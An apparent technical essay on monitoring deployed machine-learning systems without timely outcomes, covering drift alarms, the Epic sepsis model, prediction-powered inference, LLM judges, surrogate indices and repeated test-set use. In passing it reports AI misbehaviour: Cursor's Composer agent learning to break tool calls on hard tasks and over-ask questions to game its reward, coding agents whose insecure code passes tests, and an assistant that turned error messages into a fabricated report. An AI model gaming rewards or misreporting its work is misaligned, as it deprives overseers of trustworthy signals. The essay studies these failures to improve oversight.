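In a twelve-week simulation of how the method might work in practice, five faults developed in the subscription data while outcomes arrived 37 days late. The method's estimates were closer to the truth on average than those from reweighting, but they missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8. That drop was in the original data, unrelated to the added faults, and coincided with a near doubling of the share of subscribers who left. Its cause is unknown.

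In most of these experiments, the researchers identified the faults for the method. When they left some of four simultaneous faults unidentified, the errors grew. They also caution that the results may not extend to continually retrained models, so the experiments provide limited evidence about adaptive systems.

### The model's own confidence

Most classifiers give a probability with each prediction, and the average of these probabilities is an estimate of accuracy. If a model is 95% sure of 600 predictions and 70% sure of 400 others, we expect 570 + 280 = 850 of the 1,000 to be right. A variant uses old labelled data to set a threshold. If the model got 84% of held-out cases right, the developer finds the confidence level that 84% of those cases exceed, then uses the share of new cases above that level as the estimate.

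The first version requires the model to be calibrated on the new data, and the second requires confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones about as well as before. A failed join breaks both assumptions. The model assigns the same confidence to its prediction for a subscriber whose history is missing as for one who really stopped listening. If its confidence is 90% for every prediction, the average is still 90% when accuracy is 60%. Concept shift also breaks both assumptions. After tastes in comedies and documentaries reversed, a recommender that relied on its old estimates would have assigned the same confidence as before.

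### Disagreement among models

Equally accurate models often disagree on unfamiliar data, and disagreement is a sign of error. When two models give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 30% of cases, their average error rate is at least 15%. Agreement doesn't guarantee a low error rate, because both models may be wrong about the same cases.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, build an alarm on this idea, called D3M. It doesn't estimate accuracy, only whether accuracy has fallen. During training, the last layer of a neural network learns a probability distribution over its outputs instead of single values. The average of this distribution gives the deployed model's predictions ȳ, and random draws from it give alternative predictions ŷ. For a sample of m inputs and K draws,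 the program computes the largest disagreement:

φ = max over k of (1/m) × (number of inputs where ŷ in draw k differs from ȳ)

Before deployment, the program computes φ for many samples of held-out inputs to establish how much disagreement is normal. In use, it computes φ for each new sample and raises an alarm if the value exceeds a threshold, such as 90% of the earlier values. At that threshold, about 10% of samples should raise an alarm even when nothing has changed. At this stage the program doesn't need outcomes or the training data, which hospitals may not be allowed to keep using.

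Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets where models were known to do worse after a shift: heart disease records from different hospitals, CIFAR-10.1 (a rebuilt collection of small photographs), and tissue slides from different hospitals. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm. Detectron is an earlier disagreement method that needs the training data and retrains models during monitoring. The drift test trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones.

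| Data | D3M, 10 inputs | D3M, 20 inputs | D3M, 50 inputs | Detectron, 50 inputs | Drift test, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 38% | 25% | 69% | 82% | 98% |
| Photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% | 83% | 4% |
| Tissue slides | 89% | 93% | 99% | 96% | 59% |

D3M's detection rate for heart disease was erratic. With 50 inputs, it had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs, and it was lower with 20 inputs than with 10. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this shortcoming. A hospital would probably want larger samples before trusting either an alarm or the lack of one.

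They also prove guarantees for an idealised version of the method with two classes. These assume that the true relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same, so they don't cover concept shift or the failed join. In the music example, D3M would receive the same inputs under both explanations and couldn't tell them apart. Even without concept shift, the detection rate stays close to the false alarm rate, whatever the sample size, if the alternative models disagree with the deployed one at least as much on old inputs as on new ones. A more accurate deployed model makes this less likely.

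### What a drift alarm can tell an operator

Many operators simply monitor whether the inputs have changed. Leest and colleagues note that engineers use these drift metrics as substitutes for performance, even though they correlate only weakly with it.

Inputs can drift without hurting a model's performance. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then applied it to later half-year periods. Performance hardly fell, and D3M raised fewer false alarms than the drift detectors did. In week 6 of the subscription simulation, a join failed for a substantial share of users, but repairing it would have helped little, and changed payment codes were doing more damage. Performance can even improve during drift, as when the flu model's accuracy rose slightly in summer.

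Harm can also occur without a drift alarm. On the rebuilt photographs, the drift test in the table raised an alarm 4% of the time, less than its 10% allowance for false alarms, although the models' performance had fallen. People's tastes can also reverse without changing the inputs, in which case no test on the inputs could detect the reversal. An alarm is a reason to investigate, but finding out whether performance has fallen requires at least some true outcomes.

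### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital software, released a model that warns staff which patients may develop sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations in Michigan. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 that involved sepsis, or 67%, while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary by NHLBI, the US institute that supported the research. The model caught 843 cases, compared with the roughly 460 that alerts for a random 18% of patients would have caught.

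Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, but University of Michigan researchers found 0.63. IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, also from the University of Michigan, attributes the gap to the outcome Epic used. The developers identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Sepsis that clinicians missed may therefore never have been counted, and a model could score well by predicting what doctors were already about to do. The Michigan team used a definition of sepsis closer to official ones and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

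AUCs for the first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 in outside evaluations, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can tune on their own records. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that the new version's training used a consensus definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. But with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis. In August 2025, four years after the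 Michigan study, over 100 organisations were still using the original.

The new evaluation also has missing outcomes. Its definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, so it left out patients who had sepsis but never got treatment. Alerts may also have prompted doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, which would make the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues think this effect was probably small, because sepsis rates stayed at their historical levels and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) point out in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that alerts can also make a model look less accurate, because clinicians who act on a correct warning may prevent the outcome that would have confirmed it.

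*From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, states that most clinical models in use are never systematically re-evaluated.

### Silent failures in AI agents

Errors in AI agents can also stay hidden because a language model can turn an error message into a plausible report. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 incidents in a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs. In one incident, a malformed character caused a request to fail, and a logging mistake put the resulting error messages where the next step expected research notes. A language model then wrote an analysis of a nonexistent "platform crisis" at the AI company Hugging Face, and the assistant sent it to the user as a routine digest.

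The incidents went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In the shortest, the agent saved notes in a file whose name had a special meaning for the surrounding software. This caused the model to answer every message with a code word that another component removed, so the user received nothing. In the longest, backups to an external disk failed because the operating system denied access. The operating system also blocked the tools the operators used to investigate, so these returned empty results that looked normal.

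People reading the assistant's output found about 70% of the failures. The system's 4,286 automated tests kept passing through most of the incidents. Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the audit in place before them could have fully caught none and given partial warning of two. Checks added afterwards would stop 13 of the 15 from recurring. In 12 cases, the audit had missed the problem because nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem.

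The study covers one system and one human operator, who classified the incidents with an AI assistant and without an independent reviewer. Wu included only failures that automated checks had missed, which partly explains the tests' poor record. The 70% may also reflect an unusually attentive user. The study could not include failures that nobody had noticed by its end, so some failures may have gone unnoticed for longer than 60 days.

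In software, tests often serve as a proxy for correct and secure code. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave 150 programming tasks to seven agent systems, which produced 1,030 usable results. Automated security checks flagged 252 that had passed the available functional tests, and manual review confirmed 170 of these as silent failures. The agent left out a necessary protection in 48.2% of the confirmed cases, introduced a new vulnerability in 30.6%, and added a protection that didn't fully work in 21.2%.

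One task was to fix code that ran system commands built from user input, which can let attackers run their own commands. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place. The tests passed because they used only harmless input. Some systems had a second agent review the code, but in their most common failure patterns the reviewer missed the problem.

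The 170 cases don't give a failure rate for coding agents in general. All seven systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now well outdated model, and all the tasks were in Python. Bai and colleagues chose tasks partly to find more examples of patterns they had already seen. They also counted 39 cases in which the agent's defence was only partly effective. A second researcher independently judged 35 cases as full failures, partial failures or false alarms, and agreed with the first on 28. The reviewers saw only the vulnerabilities that the automated checks flagged, so the true number among these results could be higher.

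## Checking a proxy against measured outcomes

The reviewers examined the code itself and found that some of it was insecure even though it passed its tests. An operator can similarly check any proxy by measuring the target outcome in at least some cases. Outcomes are often slow or expensive to measure, so much of the work on such checks is about learning as much as possible from a few measurements.

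### A randomised comparison group

A film service can measure what its recommender adds by giving a small, randomly chosen group of subscribers something simpler, such as random lists or one fixed list. Random assignment makes this group and the other subscribers alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded. If their outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, the recommender caused the difference.

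A marketing experiment that Chen analyses shows why a system's own metrics can't replace such a group. It randomly assigned 64,000 customers to receive an email about men's merchandise, an email about women's merchandise, or no email. Within two weeks, 1.07% of the customers who got an email bought something, compared with 0.57% of those who didn't. The emails therefore added only 0.50 percentage points, give or take 0.14. Someone who looked only at the emailed customers might credit the emails with all of their purchases, more than half of which would have happened anyway.

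The burden falls mainly on the comparison group. Suppose the recommender satisfies 60% of subscribers and random lists satisfy 55%. To measure this difference to within two percentage points, the service needs about 4,700 survey answers from each group. If one person in ten answers, each group must have 47,000 people, and about 2,350 people in the comparison group will be dissatisfied who would have been satisfied with the recommender. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many people. In medicine, a random policy is usually unacceptable, so the comparison group gets usual care, as in the cluster trial that van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend.

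The recommender must also not affect what the comparison group receives. A list of the most popular films would break this rule, because the recommender influences which films become popular.

### An outcome measured independently of the proxy

Comparing the groups on the proxy doesn't help if the proxy is in doubt. For example, one simulated user likes only category 5 and keeps clicking until they find a film they like. This user would click about 16 times on each random list, but clicks 6 times on each list from the learning server. Random lists therefore score higher on clicks, even though they please this user far less often. The A/B tests of the GPT-4o update had a similar weakness, since they relied on users' approval.

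The outcome therefore has to come from another source, such as a survey, expert review or later follow-up. The service should try to reach everyone it assigned, including people who were dissatisfied and cancelled.

Chen adds that the outcome must exist for everyone in the experiment. Satisfaction with a purchase exists only for buyers, and the emails changed who bought, so comparing satisfaction among buyers would mean comparing different kinds of people. Spending per customer avoids this problem because customers who buy nothing count as spending zero.

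### Prediction-powered inference

An operator who can afford only a few measured outcomes can combine them with a proxy that covers many more cases. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a general method for this. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a chatbot's answers people would accept, and uses a language model as an automated judge. The judge scores N answers alone, and both the judge and people score a further n answers, chosen at random from the same source. The estimate is

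(1/N) × Σ Jᵢ + (1/n) × Σ (Hⱼ − Jⱼ)

Here J is the judge's verdict and H is the human verdict, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The first term is the judge's pass rate, and the second corrects for the judge's average error, measured on the answers that people also scored.

Suppose the judge passes 90% of 10,000 answers. On 400 others, the verdicts are as follows:

| | People pass | People fail |
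|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 306 | 54 |
| Judge fails | 6 | 34 |

The judge passes 360 of these answers and people pass 312, so the correction is (312 − 360)/400, or −12 percentage points. The corrected pass rate is 78%.

The margin of error depends on how much each term varies. The judge's verdicts have a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The differences H − J have a variance of 0.136, mostly because the judge and people disagree on 60 answers. The 95% margin is

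1.96 × √(0.09/10,000 + 0.136/400) = 3.7 points

The 400 human verdicts alone also give 78%, with a margin of error of 4.1 points. The judge's verdicts alone give 90%. That figure looks precise, with a margin of only 0.6 points, but it is 12 points too high.

The 10,000 automated verdicts reduced the margin by less than half a point, about as much as 93 more human verdicts would have. Almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the correction, which is estimated from 400 answers. Even if the judge scored a million answers, the margin would be 3.6 points.

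A later version of the method, *PPI++* (2023), multiplies the judge's scores in both terms by a weight chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the original method, which can be less precise than using the human labels alone if the judge is poor. In the example, the best weight is about 0.67, and the margin falls to 3.5 points. With many automated scores, the best weight reduces the variance by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. That correlation is 0.51 here, so the reduction is about 26%.

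The developer has to estimate the best weight from the same few labels, which adds some error. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that *PPI++* can therefore do worse than the labels alone when there are few labels or the correlation is weak, and it always does worse when the correlation is zero.

The correction also depends on which answers people score and how they score them. If they score only answers that users complained about, the correction will not apply to other answers. And if they prefer flattering answers, the corrected rate will accurately estimate a flawed outcome.

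### Language models as judges

In the example, the judge agrees with people on 85% of answers. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that with 85% agreement, a judge's score for a model can be wrong by up to 15 points in either direction. The judge's uncorrected scores could then reliably rank two models only if their true scores differed by more than 30 points.

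Judges are especially unreliable when they grade models better than themselves. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and marks a model wrong whenever their answers differ. Two models get right every question the judge gets right and some of the others too, so that model A is right 90% of the time and model B 95%. A differs from the judge on 10% of the questions and B on 15%. A therefore scores 90% and B only 85%, because B gets right more of the questions the judge gets wrong.

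Prediction-powered inference would remove this bias, but it wouldn't save many labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method that removes the bias can cut the human labels needed by more than half. The proof is for pass-or-fail scores, and a slightly weaker result holds for graded ones. In their experiments, larger savings appeared only when leading models judged much weaker ones. Those models are now old, but the limit doesn't depend on how recent the models are. The limit matters most to developers of the strongest models, who may have no better model to use as a judge.

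*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compared machine translation systems. When one language model was the judge, 95% intervals based on its scores alone included the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time. Intervals that used human scores to correct the judge's bias included it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from human scores alone. The share of human labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the human and automatic score differences, so a correlation of 0.63 saves about 40%. With few labels, however, the standard significance test can produce too many false positives.

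*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini, as a judge, overestimated how often Claude 4 Opus beat a rival. *PPI++* corrected the overestimate. An older method that uses the judge's estimated error rates gave confidence intervals about three times as wide.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of adding more judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine carried about as much information as two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The panel never did better than its best single member.

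### Monitoring risk over time

A single corrected estimate describes one period, but an operator usually also wants to know when a system gets worse. Computing an ordinary 95% interval every day would eventually produce a false alarm, because each day brings another chance of error. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines prediction-powered inference with bounds that hold simultaneously at all times.

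Before deployment, the operator estimates the model's normal error rate and calculates an upper bound U on it. In use, each period brings a few cases with known outcomes and many without, and a second model predicts the missing ones. The monitor calculates a corrected error rate for the period, averages it with those of all earlier periods, and finds a lower bound L on this running average. It raises an alarm when

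L > U + tolerance

If the true running average never exceeds the normal error rate by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm stays below a limit that the operator chooses. This guarantee holds however poor the second model is and however the data shift, unlike the guarantees for monitoring without outcomes. It requires that the cases with known outcomes be a random sample of each period's cases, and that the operator use only earlier periods to set the weight on the second model's predictions.

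In the main experiments, the limit on false alarms was 25%, and each period had one case with a known outcome and 15 without. The table gives the period in which each event occurred.

| Task | True error passed the tolerance | Alarm, prediction-powered | Alarm, known outcomes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying increasingly noisy images | 600 | 760 | 800 |
| Language model given harder questions | 280 | 500 | 530 |

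A method that used no outcomes raised no alarm on the images during the test. Alarms came sooner when the predictions came from better models. On the language task, the alarm came on average at period 509 with the weakest labelling model and at period 450 with GPT-4.1.

The gains over using known outcomes alone are again modest, and both methods took a long time to react. Part of the delay comes from the running average, where a long period of good results can hide recent harm. If a model's error rate is 10% for 1,000 periods and then jumps to 30%, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the running average takes another 333 periods to pass 15%, and the alarm would come later still. The guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the monitor will catch every harmful shift.

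### The surrogate index

Risk monitoring also needs outcomes that arrive soon enough to be useful. Chen studies A/B tests in which most outcomes arrive late. In one example, customers join an email experiment over four weeks, and the outcome is whether each customer buys something within two weeks of joining. Two and a half weeks after the start, the outcome is known for only a fifth of the customers who have joined, but early signals such as website visits are available for nearly everyone.

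The surrogate index uses these signals to fill in the missing outcomes. An analyst takes the customers with known outcomes, from both groups together, and fits a model f that predicts the outcome from the early signals S and earlier facts X. The model then makes a prediction for every customer, and the estimated effect is

average of f(S, X) in the treated group − average of f(S, X) in the control group

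This works if f is accurate and the signals are a sufficient proxy given X. If the treatment also affects the outcome in a way that bypasses the signals, the index misses that part of the effect.

*PPI++* can use the same predictions without assuming sufficiency. It takes the difference between the groups among customers with known outcomes, then adjusts it for the gap between the predicted difference among those customers and that among all customers.

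Chen compared seven methods on eleven kinds of simulated data, with up to 2,000 runs per setting. The standard setting had 10,000 people, with known outcomes for a random 20%. When the proxy was sufficient and the true effect was 0.15, the typical error was 0.071 using known outcomes alone, 0.051 with *PPI++* and 0.024 with the index. In the email example, the index was as precise after two and a half weeks as the known outcomes alone would be after six. *PPI++* saved only about half a week.

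Chen then added an effect that bypassed the proxy. The check in the last column of the next table compares the index with the *PPI++* estimate and flags cases where they differ significantly at the 5% level.

| Share of the effect that bypasses the proxy | Index intervals that include the truth | *PPI++* intervals that include the truth | Runs in which the check raises a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 95% | 6% |
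| 20% | 68% | 96% | 13% |
| 40% | 2% | 96% | 63% |

### Violations too small to detect

With 10,000 people, the check usually missed violations between about 9% and 37% of the effect, which were large enough to make the index unreliable. Above about 9%, the index's 95% intervals included the true value less than 90% of the time. The check flagged the violation in more than half of the runs only above about 37%.

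The range exists because the index is more precise than the estimate the check compares it with. The index has a standard error, the typical size of its random error, of about 0.025, so a bias of only 0.016 brings the coverage of its intervals below 90%. The gap between the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.045, so the bias must reach 0.089 before the check detects it half the time.

A larger experiment doesn't solve this. With 100,000 people, the two thresholds fell to about 0.005 and 0.029, so the undetectable range moved to between 3% and 16% of the effect. The check could detect smaller violations, but the index's intervals were also narrower, so smaller violations were enough to make them unreliable. Chen found this range for only one kind of simulated data, and it may differ for other data.

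### Two marketing experiments

The email experiment, known as the Hillstrom data, shows the same pattern in real behaviour. The proxy is a visit to the website and the outcome is a purchase. The emails raised the share of customers who visited from 10.6% to 16.7%. They also seem to have changed how often a visit led to a purchase, since 5.4% of visitors without an email bought something, compared with 6.4% of visitors who got one. The index misses this change because it applies one purchase rate to all similar visitors. It therefore estimates the effect on purchases at about 0.37 percentage points, instead of the measured 0.50.

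Chen hid the outcomes of a random 80% of customers, estimated the effect from the rest, and compared the result with the difference in the full data, repeating this 500 times. On average the index was 24.9% too low, and its intervals included the full-data difference only 7.2% of the time. The check flagged only 11% of the splits. The *PPI++* intervals included the full-data difference 97% of the time, but they were only slightly more precise than those from the known outcomes alone. The full-data difference is itself an estimate, and using it as the reference somewhat overstates how often the *PPI++* intervals include the true effect.

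After adjustment for customers' earlier behaviour, the difference in purchase rates among visitors isn't quite statistically significant (p = 0.064). The evidence is much stronger in an advertising experiment by the company Criteo with 14 million users, where the purchase rate among visitors rose from 5.1% to 6.4%. Chen drew samples of different sizes from the Criteo data and again hid 80% of the outcomes.

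| Users in the sample | Index intervals that include the truth | *PPI++* intervals that include the truth | Splits in which the check raises a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 85% | 90% | 27% |
| 30,000 | 66% | 85% | 20% |
| 100,000 | 18% | 94% | 20% |
| 300,000 | 0% | 95% | 22% |
| 1 million | 0% | 92% | 56% |
| 3 million | 0% | 97% | 100% |

With 300,000 users, the index's intervals never included the truth, yet the check missed the problem nearly four times in five.

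*PPI++* also fell short in the smaller samples, because purchases were rare. With 30,000 users, only about 900 people in the control group had known outcomes, and on average fewer than two of them had bought anything. An analyst should therefore count the outcome events in each group, since even a large sample can contain very few.

A second limit is that the known outcomes in a real experiment come from the people who joined first, while those in Chen's simulations and data splits usually came from a random sample. When Chen simulated outcomes known only for early joiners, with a treatment whose effect grew over the joining period, the *PPI++* estimate was about 34% too low and its intervals included the true value only 57% of the time. With the same growing effect but a random sample of outcomes, *PPI++* worked normally.

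Better signals can reduce the index's bias without making the remaining bias easier to detect. Chen simulated data modelled on the Criteo experiment, in which an index based on visits alone was 66% too low. Adding a signal that captured half of the bypassing effect reduced the bias to 32%. The intervals still included the true value only 80% of the time, and the check flagged a problem in fewer than 6% of runs.

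### What a passed check licenses

In Chen's simulations, using the index unless the check found a problem produced 95% intervals that included the truth only about 70% of the time when 20% or 40% of the effect bypassed the proxy. Blending the two estimates according to how far apart they are does better, but on the Hillstrom data the blend was still 10.7% too low. Liu and colleagues propose a related method that chooses among several possible sets of surrogates, using an estimate that doesn't assume sufficiency as its reference. They prove that in large samples the average squared error of the method's estimate is essentially no worse than the reference's. The proof doesn't show that an interval calculated as if the chosen surrogates were sufficient would include the truth 95% of the time.

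The case for using the index is stronger when a company only has to decide which changes to launch. Chen simulated sets of 200 small experiments in which the proxy was sufficient. Compared with using known outcomes alone, the index cut the total loss from wrong decisions by 52%, and *PPI++* cut it by 12%. When a tenth of the experiments had effects opposite to what the proxy suggested, total loss was still lower with the index than with *PPI++*. But using the index led to about three harmful launches per set, compared with fewer than one for *PPI++*. A company that would find even one harmful launch very damaging might reasonably prefer *PPI++*.

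For a claim about the size of an effect, the analyst should report which violations the check could have missed. Suppose that in Chen's standard setting the index gives 0.15 and *PPI++* gives 0.18. The gap of 0.03 is well within its margin of error of about 0.09, so the check passes. But the part of the effect that bypasses the proxy could still be anywhere from −0.06 to 0.12, so the total effect could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.27. *PPI++* alone gives almost the same range, 0.08 to 0.28, so allowing for violations that the check could have missed removes the extra precision that made the index attractive.

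Passing the check therefore supports the *PPI++* interval, which was valid even without the check, but does not justify the narrower interval from the index. To use the narrower interval, the analyst needs separate evidence that the proxy is sufficient. This could come from earlier experiments that measured both the proxy and the outcome, or from good reason to think that the treatment can affect the outcome only through the measured signals. Chen recommends writing down this justification before anyone looks at the results.

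## Claims about a system that keeps being updated

A version claim is about one model, such as the film service's March release. Measuring one version carefully does not establish how the next will perform. A procedure claim is about the whole process of collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing.

A million visits to the March release can support a very precise claim about that version. But they are only one observation of the update procedure, because they all come from one update. The service's operators need to examine many updates to estimate how often they make the service worse, especially since retraining can produce a different model even on the same data.

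Medical regulators have to decide which kind of claim to approve. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* calls this the update problem. Patients lose the benefit of later learning if a regulator authorises only the version it evaluated, but they may face risks that develop after approval if it authorises a system that goes on learning.

### What a regret bound promises

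For bandits, mathematicians can prove a procedure claim before the system runs. Let μ(a) be the average reward of option a, and μ* the average reward of the best option. After T rounds in which the learner chose a₁ to a_T, its regret is

Regret(T) = T × μ* − (μ(a₁) + … + μ(a_T))

A regret bound is an upper limit on this quantity that holds whatever the options' averages are. For a standard bandit with N options and T visits, the limit grows roughly as √(NT). With two options, ignoring a constant factor, it is about 141 clicks over 10,000 visits and 1,414 over a million. The limit per hundred visits therefore falls from 1.4 clicks to 0.14, so the learner approaches the performance of the best option without knowing in advance which one it is.

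The bound limits the total loss over the whole run, so some versions can perform badly for a while. It also compares the learner only with the options available to the learner. A film server without a label for what its user likes can have no regret and still miss half of the good recommendations.

Most importantly, the regret formula uses the reward recorded in the log. The server that drew 20 clicks per list from the user who liked only category 90 could not have got more clicks with any other list, so its regret in clicks stops growing. But its regret measured in films the user likes grows by 1 per list, the maximum possible, for as long as it runs. A bound on regret in clicks would be correct here, but the user could not learn from it whether the recommendations were any good.

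### Cursor's five-hour updates

Cursor's programming agent, Composer, illustrates a procedure claim in a commercial product. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains the agent on live use. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, the company collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from interactions with the current version and turns users' responses into rewards. It then adjusts the model's weights, tests for significant regressions, and releases the new version if the results are good.

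The usual alternative is to train in simulated programming environments. Jackson and colleagues think these imitate a computer well but imitate the person directing the agent poorly. Live training removes that mismatch. Because the cycles are fast, the data also come from nearly the same model that the company is training, which makes training less likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

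In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and response delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes, dates or margins of error, and they don't say whether the first two figures are relative changes or percentage points. How often edits remain in the code is also a proxy, since a user may keep faulty code without noticing.

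During training, the agent also learned two ways to raise its reward without doing better work. The agent calls tools to read files or run commands, and the company originally discarded examples with invalid calls. The agent learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward.

A made-up example shows how breaking tool calls can raise the agent's average reward. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure −1. Of every 100 tasks, 80 are easy, with a 90% success rate, and 20 are hard, with a 30% success rate. If the agent attempts them all, it completes 78 and its average reward is 0.56. If it breaks its tool calls on the hard tasks, it completes only 72, but those 20 examples are discarded and the average reward on the other 80 is 0.80. The company's decision to discard invalid calls left some outcomes missing, and the agent's behaviour determined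 which ones. The company fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

In the other exploit, the agent learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the editing rate would have kept falling steeply. Jackson and colleagues caught this through monitoring and changed the reward. They don't explain how they discovered the broken tool calls.

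### Whether real users expose exploits

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward exploits a bigger risk but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want to finish their work, so they object when the model cheats. Each attempted exploit then becomes a bug report that the company can use to improve its training.

This is plausible for failures that users can see, since someone whose agent repeatedly breaks off a task will notice. But as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, a higher reward means a better model only if the reward captures what users want. This is the assumption of a sufficient proxy, and it was false in both of their examples. Users may well have disliked the broken calls, but the company was discarding exactly those examples, so somebody had to look at something other than the reward to find the problem.

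Users also can't report faults they don't notice. Insecure code can pass every test, and users approved of the flattering GPT-4o update. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but if a fault surfaces after a week, the company may have released more than 30 newer versions by then. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks, for which feedback will be rarer but will concern a complete result.

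### Reusing one test set

A company that releases a version every five hours would test about 1,750 versions a year. If it tests them all on the same cases, their scores gradually become less trustworthy.

Suppose a developer measures the accuracy of k models on n test cases. If the developer fixed all k models before seeing any score, then with probability 1 − δ every score is within

√(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

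of the model's true accuracy. Because k appears inside a logarithm, testing many models costs little. With 10,000 cases and δ at 5%, the limit is 1.4 percentage points for one model and 2.3 for a thousand.

Developers, however, usually see each result before deciding what to try next, so later models depend on the test cases. Even if they learn only whether each model passed, each test can lead to either of two next models, so the k models tested come from as many as 2ᵏ − 1 possible ones. A guarantee must cover all of these, so 2ᵏ − 1 replaces k in the formula.

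| Test cases | Models tested | Limit if the developer fixed them in advance | Limit if each depends on earlier passes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |
| 10,000 | 20 | 1.8 points | 3.0 points |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 2.3 points | 18.7 points |
| 500 | 1 | 6.1 points | 6.1 points |
| 500 | 20 | 8.2 points | 13.2 points |

Large errors can occur. A developer could submit 1,000 sets of random answers to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions, learning only whether each set scored above 50%. The developer then reverses the answers in every set that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote across all the sets. The vote gets about 60% of the test right, but it would get only 50% of new questions right.

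Developers rarely set out to do this, and evidence from practice suggests a milder problem than the worst case. Models scored lower on the rebuilt ImageNet test set but kept their order, even though researchers had compared models on the original images for years. If the leading models had been ahead because of repeated use of the old images, they should have lost their lead on the new ones, so most of the drop probably came from differences between the two sets of images.

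That is reassuring for large public benchmarks on which people compare models by hand. It is weaker evidence for automatic searches through thousands of variants, or for medicine, where labelled cases are expensive and test sets are often small. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) notes that the existing approach is to test each modification on new data, and that reusing test data can drastically increase the rate of false approvals. The paper represents the possible sequences of approvals and refusals as a tree and limits the chance of approving even one unacceptable modification anywhere in the tree. The method is meant to work with small test sets while still detecting real improvements.

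Testing each update on new cases doesn't by itself solve the problem of repeated testing. If a developer proposes 20 unacceptable updates and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

### Small losses that add up

Losses can also accumulate when every test result is correct. Developers often accept an update if it is not much worse than the current version, because a change may have other benefits and no test can show that two versions are exactly equal. If the permitted loss is one percentage point and every update loses that much, a system that starts at 90% accuracy falls to 70% after twenty updates, even though every update passed its test. Statisticians call this bio-creep, a term from trials that test whether a new drug is not much worse than an existing one.

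In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) compared six rules for approving updates to medical software. They measured sensitivity, the share of ill patients the software identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update was acceptable if it was at most five points worse on either measure and better on at least one. The table shows the average of sensitivity and specificity, in per cent. The first two columns of results give this figure at the end of a simulation, and the last gives its average over the whole simulation.

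| Rule | Proposals slowly get worse | Proposals rise and fall | Developer retrains on growing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8 | 69.7 | 63.1 |
| Approve everything | no better than guessing | 71.2 | 92.5 |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9 | 74.9 | 86.5 |
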